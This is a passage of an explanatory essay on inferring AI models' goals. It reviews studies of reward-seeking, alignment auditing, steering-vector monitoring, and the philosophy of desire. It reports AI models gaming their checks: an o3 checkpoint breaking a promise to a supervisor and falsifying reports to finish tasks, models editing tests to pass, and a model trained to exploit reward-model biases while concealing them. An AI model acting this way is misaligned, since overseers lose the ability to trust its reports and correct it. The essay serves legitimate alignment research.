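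Evaluators can reduce *I* to zero by drawing their tests at random from real conversations. A model that passes 1,000 such tests probably misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of conversations. But a model that misbehaves in one conversation in a million would almost certainly pass them all too, without recognising that it was being tested.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believe about their grader by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so the models can't imitate an AI described in them. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than a prompt because a capable model may treat a prompt describing the grader's preferences as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code that the user wanted.

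Teaching a model a single belief gave ambiguous results. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership endorses EU law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes may adopt that preference because it infers that users share it.

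They therefore train two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is the gap between the copies:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *R* is the share of outputs with feature *f* (such as comprehensions), *G* is the grader, *D* is the other party, and ¬*f* is the alternative to *f*. A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the other party. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each share to log-odds before subtracting, because a share already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

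A simple choice model helps to interpret this number. Suppose the log-odds of using *f* are the sum of the model's own taste *b*, a weight $w_G$ that is added if the grader prefers *f* and subtracted if it prefers the alternative, and a weight $w_D$ that works the same way for the other party. The first copy's log-odds are $b + w_G - w_D$, and the second copy's are $b - w_G + w_D$, so the gap is

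$$2(w_G - w_D)$$

The design cancels out the model's own taste, as intended. But only the difference between the two weights is identifiable, because adding the same constant to every party's weight changes nothing. The same is true of adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt.

### Results from a training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that they expected to matter least. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three points of coding style, the gap between the grader and each of the other three grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three changed much less. The increase in the grader's gaps was clear on short Python problems, but smaller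 and less certain on a set of longer programming exercises.

Only differences between weights are identifiable, so the pattern could mean that the grader's weight rose or that the other three parties' weights all fell by the same amount. The EU law helps to decide between these. If its weight was close to zero from the start, that weight could not have fallen much, so the grader's must have risen.

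Another possibility is that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, which would have magnified every gap. The flat gaps among the other parties don't rule this out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that those gaps were near zero, so magnifying them would have made little difference. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

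They then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, with the log-odds gap worked out from the percentages:

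| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded completion. A second test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late one.

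To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers plausibly attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Training did shift the gaps towards users, so the method measured a change in disposition more reliably than it identified the strongest disposition.

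They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken up reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

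The contrast works only if the model remembers both the grader's preference and the leadership's. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues print, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. A model that remembers only the grader's preference could again infer that everyone shares it. This is less of a concern for the honesty result, since a model hardly needs the documents to learn that its developers disapprove of broken promises. Højmark and colleagues add that a small gap on a new model might only mean that the documents didn't work. Their evidence of a rise during training also comes from a single run.

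### Approval for its own sake, or as a means

If we trust the contrast, it rules out the explanation that the late checkpoint breaks its promise because it thinks its developers would want it to. It doesn't show why the grader's opinion matters to the model. A model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it so that training won't modify some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition of reward-seeking covers both cases, because in both the model does whatever it believes the grader rewards.

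Potential shaping creates the same ambiguity, since an agent could appear to value a place that was only a step towards its goal. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses it as a means should behave differently if the grader loses its power over them. Højmark and colleagues point out that the second model has no reason to go on satisfying graders who can no longer affect anything it cares about. Researchers could therefore teach one copy of a model that its scores still shape its training, and another that nobody uses them any more. If both copies kept following the grader, that would be evidence that the model values approval for its own sake, although a habit left over from when approval was useful would look the same.

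The experiment also assumes that the documents change only the model's beliefs. If the fine-tuning also made honesty more important to the model, the measured gap could reflect that as well as the change in its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more salient to the early checkpoint, which broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. An effect that is equal in both copies cancels in the log-odds gap, as the model's own taste does.

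### A probability for every reward

We can also compare many possible rewards at once by working out how probable each one is, given the model's outputs. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained small language models, with 70 million to about a billion parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts that a model wrote for the same prompt, one before this training and one after.

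They represent each text *o* by a list of numerical features φ(*o*) taken from a language model, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ·φ(*o*). The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that the trained model's text beats the original's:

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot[\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big)$$

The constant α sets the unit. The prior for each weight in θ is a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the observed pairs given the weights, which gives a posterior distribution over the weights. The pairs are split into five rounds, and the posterior from each round is the prior for the next.

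With Llama-3.2-1B, the posterior narrowed in every round and its predictions improved. Bou and colleagues then used the average reward from each round to train the original model. The reward from the first round led to text that avoided toxic words but went off topic, repeated itself or broke off. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The published version of the paper (2026) extends the method from toxicity to helpfulness.

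The failure in the first round shows that a reward can fit the available pairs and still go wrong when a model optimises it. But the narrowing is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose swearing and insults always occur together in the data. The pairs then determine only the sum of their weights, say −2. With equal priors centred on zero, the average estimate gives each a weight of −1. A weight of −2 for swearing and 0 for insults fits the pairs just as well, and would mean that the model gives insults no weight. The equal split comes from the prior, and more pairs of the same kind will never change it.

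Bou and colleagues measure how much the posterior narrows by the logarithm of its volume. This falls as the sum of the weights becomes better known, even if their difference stays as uncertain as at the start. Their method also approximates the posterior by treating the weights as independent, which in effect measures the uncertainty about each weight while holding the others fixed. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data reduce the variance of their sum to 0.01, the approximation gives each weight a variance of about 0.01, but the true variance is about 0.5. An auditor who relied on this approximation would be confident that the model dislikes insults, even though the data can't show this.

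The form of the reward also rules out a separate constant for each prompt, because the features describe the text and not the prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt couldn't determine such constants, since they would cancel out. Ruling them out is reasonable for toxicity, but a helpful answer to one question may be useless as an answer to another.

For these reasons, the training results show that the inferred reward is good enough for imitation, but not that it is the trained model's goal. The "choices" in the data aren't the model's own, since it never saw the two texts side by side. The inferred reward describes how training changed the model's writing. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* introduces Obj-Disco, a tool for a related task. It compares checkpoints during training to break a reward signal down into objectives in plain English, such as giving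 more detail, and captures over 90% of the behaviour that popular open-source reward models encourage. In one case, it found that a reward model was also making a language model more permissive about illegal activities. A developer could use this finding to correct the reward model, but the tool identifies what training encourages, which is not the same as what the model wants.

### Finding a planted goal

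Researchers can test whether an audit finds a model's goal by training that goal into the model themselves. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This suggests that behaviour alone was not enough in practice, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

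Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 biases, such as favouring film recommendations or country populations in brackets. They then rewarded it for indulging most of these biases, and finally trained it not to admit this when asked.

Such a model might have one goal, to score well with reward models, or dozens of unrelated habits. Either would produce the same behaviour on the biases it had practised, so the researchers left five biases out of the reward stage. Afterwards, the model exploited these five more often too, as we would expect if it had learned to look for whatever reward models rate highly. A model trained only to copy high-scoring answers generalised less well, even though its earlier training included the same documents. A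 behavioural test did separate the two explanations, but only because the researchers knew which biases to hold out.

An auditor who didn't know about the biases would have had a harder time. After the final stage, the model almost never confessed, even when an automated questioner had been given the secret. Anthropic's teams had also tested the original model indirectly, by having it write the user's side of a conversation or continue a third-person description of "the assistant". These methods exposed its biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively, but exposed almost nothing in the replica.

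Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the replica's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. One feature was active when the model added a population figure, used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged people to vote, and also when it processed the documents about the biases. We would expect a shared feature if the habits came from one underlying goal, and it is hard to explain if they have nothing in common.

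This evidence has gaps, though. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label doesn't make its meaning obvious. The researchers knew what they were looking for when they found the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. They also didn't report switching it off to see whether the habits stopped. The feature might only detect text that resembles the training documents.

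### Mistaken maps

Internal evidence could also help with the problem of the losing chess player, whose goal we couldn't separate from her mistakes. If we can read an agent's beliefs, we can check whether a bad move would have been good if those beliefs were true. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this idea to GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square on a grid. The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

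The figure needs a baseline because two of the four possible moves on an open grid are often equally good, so a move that is wrong on the real grid has a fair chance of being right on any slightly different map. Overall, the decoded maps accounted for fewer of the model's moves than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%). The probe locates the model and the goal only roughly, which may explain the shortfall, but its errors could equally make the decoded maps appear to match some of the wrong moves.

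The researchers also added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Perhaps it mistakenly believed that the key would be useful, or perhaps training on text about games had given it a liking for keys. The decoded map can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it records where things are but not how much the model values them.

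It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. When the researchers altered activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probe had worked, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or just before the model outputs its move. They leave open whether the decoded map causally affects the moves.

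### Which direction is the model's own?

Changing a model's activations and watching the effect gives better evidence of what the model uses than reading the activations does. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and pushing the model's activations against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This effect makes it hard to dismiss the representation as a by-product, but it isn't enough to show that the direction they pushed along is the model's concept of its grader.

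The usual technique is steering. To make a model more formal, researchers average its activations over prompts that call for formal writing, subtract the average over casual ones, and add the resulting vector *v* to the activations while the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why the effect on the output can't single out *v*. For small changes, steering with strength α shifts the model's next-word scores by about α*Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of how strongly each score responds to each activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the scores, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

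$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

The vectors *v* and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically, and so does *v* plus any multiple of $v_0$.

In a model with three activations, of which only the first two affect the output, steering with (2, 1, 0) has the same effect as steering with (2, 1, 5). The two vectors can give different results if engineers also use them to monitor the model, by multiplying each entry by the matching activation and adding up the products. If the activations are (1, 0, −1), the first vector gives 2 and the second gives −3. So if adding one of these vectors makes the model more formal, adding any other vector with the same first two entries does too, but whether the monitor indicates that the model is in a formal state now depends on which vector the engineers happened to choose.

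How much this matters depends on how many directions have no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath put the share at 86–94% of the activation space in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Their counts of active directions, 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen, imply a higher share of 93–99%. However, they counted the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts, not the directions that affect the output. With one set of activations per prompt, the activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of the space would look inactive in any large model. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two kinds of direction coincide.

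Venkatesh and Kurapath also added random vectors at right angles to *v* and measured five traits of the resulting text, such as politeness and sentiment. The average differences were negligible by the usual statistical standard. But the added vectors did change the next-word scores. Steering Qwen towards formality moved its scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. They stress that this second distance is only 0.71 times the distance between the effects of *v* and of a random vector. But the tips of two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either vector is long, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if the added direction affected the scores as much as any other. In Llama the ratios were somewhat lower, between 0.47 and 0.68.

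The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the theorem's. Many different vectors have about the same effect on a trait as measured by classifiers, although they don't leave the output unchanged. This still undermines the inference from "steering along this direction changes honesty" to "this direction is how the model represents honesty".

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a conference abstract with a closely related result, lists four kinds of assumption that can restore identification: that the underlying traits vary independently, that each involves only a few components, that the direction holds across several environments, and that it is consistent from layer to layer. The first two are assumptions about how the model is organised, much like the assumption that a person's reward is simple. The other two are closer to additional evidence,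 like the evidence an observer gets by moving the walls of a maze. Changing the prompts may not be enough, since Venkatesh and Kurapath found that their near-equivalent vectors mostly stayed near-equivalent on new topics and genres. They didn't test whether assumptions of these kinds recover a unique direction.

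## What would make it true that a model wants something?

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a model maximises utility doesn't help predict what it will do. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this by taking whatever policy an agent follows and defining a utility function that equals 1 each time the agent does what that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy then achieves the maximum at every step. We saw versions of this earlier with the chess player who wants to make exactly the moves she makes and the courier whose reward is the logarithm of her own policy. Shah applies it to a robot that only twitches, which maximises expected utility but doesn't seem to want anything.

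Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem puts conditions on an agent's preferences, but how many such cases it excludes depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the original apple. If utility depends only on what they hold at the end, and more money is better, no utility function fits these choices. If utility can depend on the whole history, the choices could fit someone who enjoys swapping fruit. Shah points out that when outcomes are whole histories and there is no randomness, the conditions reduce to transitivity, which we can always satisfy by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

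Shah argues against inferring that a system has goals from the fact that it is intelligent, though he accepts that people may well build systems that have goals. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the theorems still describe a pressure toward such behavior. That seems right for an agent that already cares about money, because it has a reason to stop paying for circular swaps. Training can apply similar pressure from outside, since a procedure that grades results will penalise a system for repeatedly returning to where it started. However, both arguments assume an agent or a trainer that cares about outcomes, and the theorems don't establish that assumption.

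We can also read the claim that a model wants something as a claim that the goal helps explain its behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Fernandez, 2019) counts behaviour as goal-directed when describing it by its consequences gives a shorter way to predict it. A twitching robot doesn't qualify, because "it twitches" is already as short as a prediction can be and adding a utility function wouldn't shorten it.

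### Wants as part of the best interpretation

Some philosophers hold that having a want consists in this kind of explanatory usefulness. Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, the system has those beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret people only by following a principle of charity, under which we take them to be mostly consistent and mostly right by our own lights. David Lewis, in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He answered with a set of constraints, including that Karl's attitudes should make sense of his actions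 and be roughly the ones we would have formed if we had lived his life.

This family of views is called interpretationism. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), summarise it as the view that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires on this view, and that it doesn't require consciousness.

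Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes without normative assumptions, and interpretationism changes the status of those assumptions. If the losing chess player has a goal hidden behind her behaviour, the assumptions are guesses about that goal and may be wrong. For an interpretationist, they are part of what we mean by "wanting". The theory that she wants to lose, but mistakenly acts and reacts as if she wanted to win (her lessons, her prize money, her tears), is then a bad interpretation, and no further fact could make it true.

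The assumptions are harder to supply for a language model. We have a fair idea of what we would want if we had lived Karl's life, but nobody has much idea of what they would want after reading a large part of the internet and then having a grader score millions of their answers. Constraints that nearly settle what a person wants may therefore leave a great deal open about a model.

### When interpretations tie

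Davidson compared choosing between two interpretations that satisfy every constraint equally well to choosing between grams and ounces. The comparison works if one interpretation merely doubles the utilities in the other, because both make the same predictions. It doesn't work for "get the coin" and "go right", which fitted the CoinRun agent's behavior equally well only on the levels it had seen in training. Interpretationists want the best account of what an agent would do as well as what it has done, and the agent was already disposed to run past a misplaced coin before researchers tested it with one.

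Lewis doubted that two different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He thought that a proof of two such solutions would only show that we had missed a constraint. Dennett allowed that two interpretations might be equally good overall even though they sometimes make different predictions, with no deeper fact to decide between them. For example, suppose "it wants to please the user" and "it wants to finish the task" each correctly predict 90 of a model's 100 yes-or-no decisions. Both are right on the same 80 decisions, and each is right on a different 10 of the other 20. More data of the same kind won't break this tie, since each interpretation describes only part of what the model does.

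A reasonable rule for such cases is that a want is real if every best interpretation includes it, unreal if none does, and indeterminate otherwise. This resembles the earlier test of whether a claim is true of every goal that fits the data. In that test, though, the courier might have a definite reward that her driving did not reveal. Here the interpretations already account for everything the agent would do, so no further behavior could decide between them. What they share may be less than we wanted to know. If "it likes keys" and "it thinks keys are useful" fit equally well in every possible situation, the only fact would be that the model goes out of its way to get keys, for one reason or the other.

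### A score for how well a goal explains behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict an agent by supposing that it pursues a utility function *U* than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

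Here *D* runs over the agent's decisions, |*D*| is the number of options at each, and π_β is the Boltzmann-rational policy for *U* with reliability β. We choose the β that best predicts the agent's actual policy π, so an agent can be goal-directed without being very good at reaching its goal.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If *U* is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is log 2, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

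The score measures evidence per decision. Over twenty typical moves, the cheese hypothesis predicts the first mouse's moves about 47 times better than guessing does, and the perfect mouse's moves about a million times better.

Doubling the utilities doesn't affect the score, because halving β gives back the same predictions. If we had fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse's average log-probability would have been −0.13 for the original utilities and −0.018 for the doubled ones, as if the mouse were more strongly directed at twice the cheese. β can also be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the measure is about whether a result is an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. But the score doesn't show whether the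 mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it, a serious omission for anyone who wants to know what the mouse is after. They mention a simple repair, making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. This charitably assumes that an agent is pursuing whatever it is better than chance at achieving.

The formula also shows why the range of situations matters. Compare the perfect mouse with one that always goes right:

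| Mouse | Cheese on either side: score for cheese | Cheese on either side: score for being on the right | Cheese always on the right: score for either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last column shows the CoinRun problem again. The middle columns distinguish the two mice, but only because we thought to measure both the cheese and the side. MacDermott and colleagues note that a low score may mean we measured the wrong thing.

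The triviality objection returns if a goal may refer to the agent's own actions, since any agent that acts predictably then gets the maximum score. Scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes would tell us very little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. That helps less when each action leaves its own trace in the world, such as a transcript saved on a disk.

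In a test on a small grid with a cliff, researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for its true reward fell because more policies did well by that reward. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. It looked as if it wanted only those squares, so the best-scoring goal was narrower than the one that had produced its behaviour.

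They also prove that if an agent can affect a distant result only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer result as for the distant one. A mouse that has to open a door to reach the cheese will score at least as high for opening the door as for reaching the cheese. So if a grader's approval is the only route to whatever else a model might value, we can't use MEG to tell whether the model values that approval for its own sake.

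The goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees also predicts a thermostat's behavior almost perfectly. Dennett treated thermostats as a limiting case of having beliefs and desires. They rank low on MEG's scale because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions an agent makes and the number of options in each. One on-or-off choice can contribute up to 0.69, whereas forty chess moves with thirty options each can contribute up to about 136. The formula doesn't settle whether any score is high enough to count as wanting something.

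### A goal inside the system

Suppose one chess program searches for moves that lead to a win, and another looks up the same moves in an astronomically large table. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to say that both want to win or that neither does. On representationalist views, associated with Jerry Fodor and Dretske, a want requires an internal state that represents the wanted thing and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Only the first program has such a state. Relatedly, Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for someone to write it down inside a system.

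Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent things. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. They explain that if we edit the activations so that they mark a black square as white, and the predicted moves change to suit the altered board, then the network is using that representation.

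This is evidence of something like a belief about the board. To get similar evidence of a want, we would need to find a state that represents an outcome and edit it to represent a different one, without changing the model's picture of the world. The model should then act in ways that would bring about the new outcome if that picture were accurate, using different means in different settings. Steering a model towards formality falls well short of this test, because it changes how the model writes but doesn't show that the model would use an unfamiliar method to produce a formal text if the usual one were blocked.

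Dispositional accounts require that flexibility but no particular internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Coding agents are the best current candidates. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this hard to dismiss, but list some complications: a user's prompt sets the agent's goal, most agents start each session from scratch, and training may have left a mix of tendencies with no overall order of priority. The first complication seems the weakest, because an employee can want to complete tasks that her manager sets.

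They consider instability the most serious threat. If a slight change of wording makes a model act quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as serving one goal. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess with us wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. This second reply needs independent evidence of what the model thinks will please the user. Otherwise we can make it fit any output by adjusting the supposed belief, as in the umbrella example. Højmark and colleagues' method of teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs is one way to get such evidence.

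Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even complete access may not be enough, because a probe can fail to distinguish the states we care about. For example, a lawyer may act on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, and it guides action much as belief does. We tell the two apart by checking whether the attitude changes with the practical stakes, as acceptance does but belief shouldn't. In Yamin and colleagues' study, one version of Llama changed its stated probabilities of disease when the researchers mentioned the consequences of error, so by this test it looks more like a system that accepts than one that believes.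 The same problem arises for desire, since a state that represents an outcome as good might mean that the model wants it, or only that the model has registered that the user does.

Friedman and Duede also describe an account of desire that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use to argue that models have desires. On this account, a system desires something if it meets enough of these conditions: it is disposed to act to bring the thing about, to take pleasure in it, to believe that it is good, to attend to reasons for it, and to notice information that bears on it. Models could meet some of these conditions and not others. In Zhou and Ackerman's competitions, models ranked outcomes consistently but didn't write better essays to bring about outcomes they ranked highly. This is evidence that the models didn't meet the first condition in that setting, but it doesn't show whether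 they met the others.

Cook and colleagues argue that language models don't want anything, because they aren't sentient. This follows only if wanting requires feeling. Interpretationists deny that it does, and on the list account a lack of pleasure would count against desire without ruling it out. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for states that we can attribute on the basis of behaviour without settling whether they are real beliefs and desires. Attributing a quasi-desire is enough for predicting what a model will do, but it may not be enough for deciding whether frustrating that desire would harm the model.

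### The sceptical argument

Some critics think no evidence could ever show what a model has learned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that we can never know whether a model has a misaligned interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves, and that safety testing can at best create an illusion of success. He relies on an old puzzle about induction. Every helpful answer a model has given fits the goal "be helpful", but it also fits "be helpful until 2030", "be helpful until 2031", and so on. For any goal we want the model to have, infinitely many goals we don't want fit its record equally well.

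A model's record fits "it is helpful", but it fits "it is helpful until a certain date" equally well, for infinitely many future dates. The same problem arises in everything else we study. All the emeralds anyone has examined fit "emeralds are green until 2030", but people don't worry about that in practice. The number of alternatives doesn't make them probable, either. Someone could give "it is helpful" a prior probability of 90%, the first cut-off date 5%, the second 2.5%, and so on, and the infinitely many alternatives would together have only 10%. Those figures are assumptions that don't come from the model's record. But science needs assumptions of this kind too, so if the argument shows that alignment is impossible, it also shows that engineering is impossible.

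Investigators can also make an arbitrary rival hypothesis harder to defend. For example, a model that will turn harmful in 2030 must have some way of telling the date, so they can tell it that the year is 2031 and see what it does. If it stays helpful, the sceptic has to suppose that it recognised the trick, and investigators can look for the mechanism it would need to do that. No finite search can rule out every possible mechanism, but each new defence of the hypothesis requires a more elaborate model, and we need some reason to think that training would produce one.

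The comparison with emeralds is less reassuring when a rival goal is simple and training could plausibly produce it. "Please the grader" is about as simple as "help the user", and training can reward both equally. "Behave well during tests" is also simple, and a model, unlike an emerald, may be able to detect when it is being tested. These rivals deserve attention because we can explain how training might have produced them. The infinitely many rivals that differ only in their cut-off dates do not add to the concern.

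### The network or the character?

It is unclear what "the model" refers to when we ask what it wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as something like an author. In its first phase of training, it learns to continue text of all kinds, which requires it to model the people in the text. For example, to continue a story in which David secretly pursues the job his friend Linda wants, it has to keep track of both characters' aims. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines users read. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to discuss the goals of Linda, David or the Assistant, but are more doubtful about attributing goals to the network that writes them.

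In one example from Marks and colleagues, someone else wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which were about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and then planned how to hide this goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about dangerous AI, so a model asked to continue the thoughts of an AI with a secret will tend to mention them. The statement is good evidence about the character that the opening words prompted the model to play, but very poor evidence about the Assistant in ordinary use.

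The same idea accounts for the results on insecure code. Someone who slips security flaws into a program unasked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more like that person. Someone who writes insecure code because a class requires it is doing what was asked, which would explain why training on those examples did so little harm.

It is less clear whether the network behind the character has aims of its own. It may have them and play the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Or it may have no aims and run the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is closer to the truth. Both views imply the same text wherever staying in character would serve the hidden aims, so we can't tell from ordinary conversations which is right.

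Other candidates exist besides the network and the character. According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers considers the abstract model, the hardware that runs it, virtual instances of the model, and threads, which are the sequences of processing that carry a single conversation. Chalmers favours entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory. Congdon regards the search for a physical location as a dead end. It matters less where the bearer of a want is than how far the want should extend:

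| Whose want | Where it should show | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation's agent | The rest of that conversation | Block the obvious means and see whether it finds another |
| The Assistant's | Any conversation in which the model plays the Assistant | Change the topic, the wording and the task |
| The network's | Whatever character it plays | Have it write stories, other characters and the user's side |

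The results of the last test can be interpreted in two ways. Dumas discusses an experiment in which Claude seemed to steer text towards outcomes it preferred even outside the Assistant's turn. The network itself could want those outcomes, or, as Dumas suggests, the Assistant could be influencing text outside its own turn. To tell these apart, researchers could train the same network to play an assistant with different preferences and check whether the bias in the text changes too.

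### How to state a want

"The mouse wants cheese" is a perfectly good sentence as long as everyone knows what it excludes. With models, people often don't, so a claim about a want should name the alternatives it rules out, the situations it covers and the assumptions behind it. Here are three examples:

| Claim | Rather than | In which situations | Assuming | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse wants the cheese | Wanting to be on the right | Corridors with cheese at either end | It can tell where the cheese is | Whether it wants the food or only the smell |
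| The late o3 checkpoint wants to satisfy its grader | Wanting to satisfy OpenAI's leadership | The coding and honesty tests it took | The invented documents changed its beliefs and not its values | Whether approval is an end or a means |
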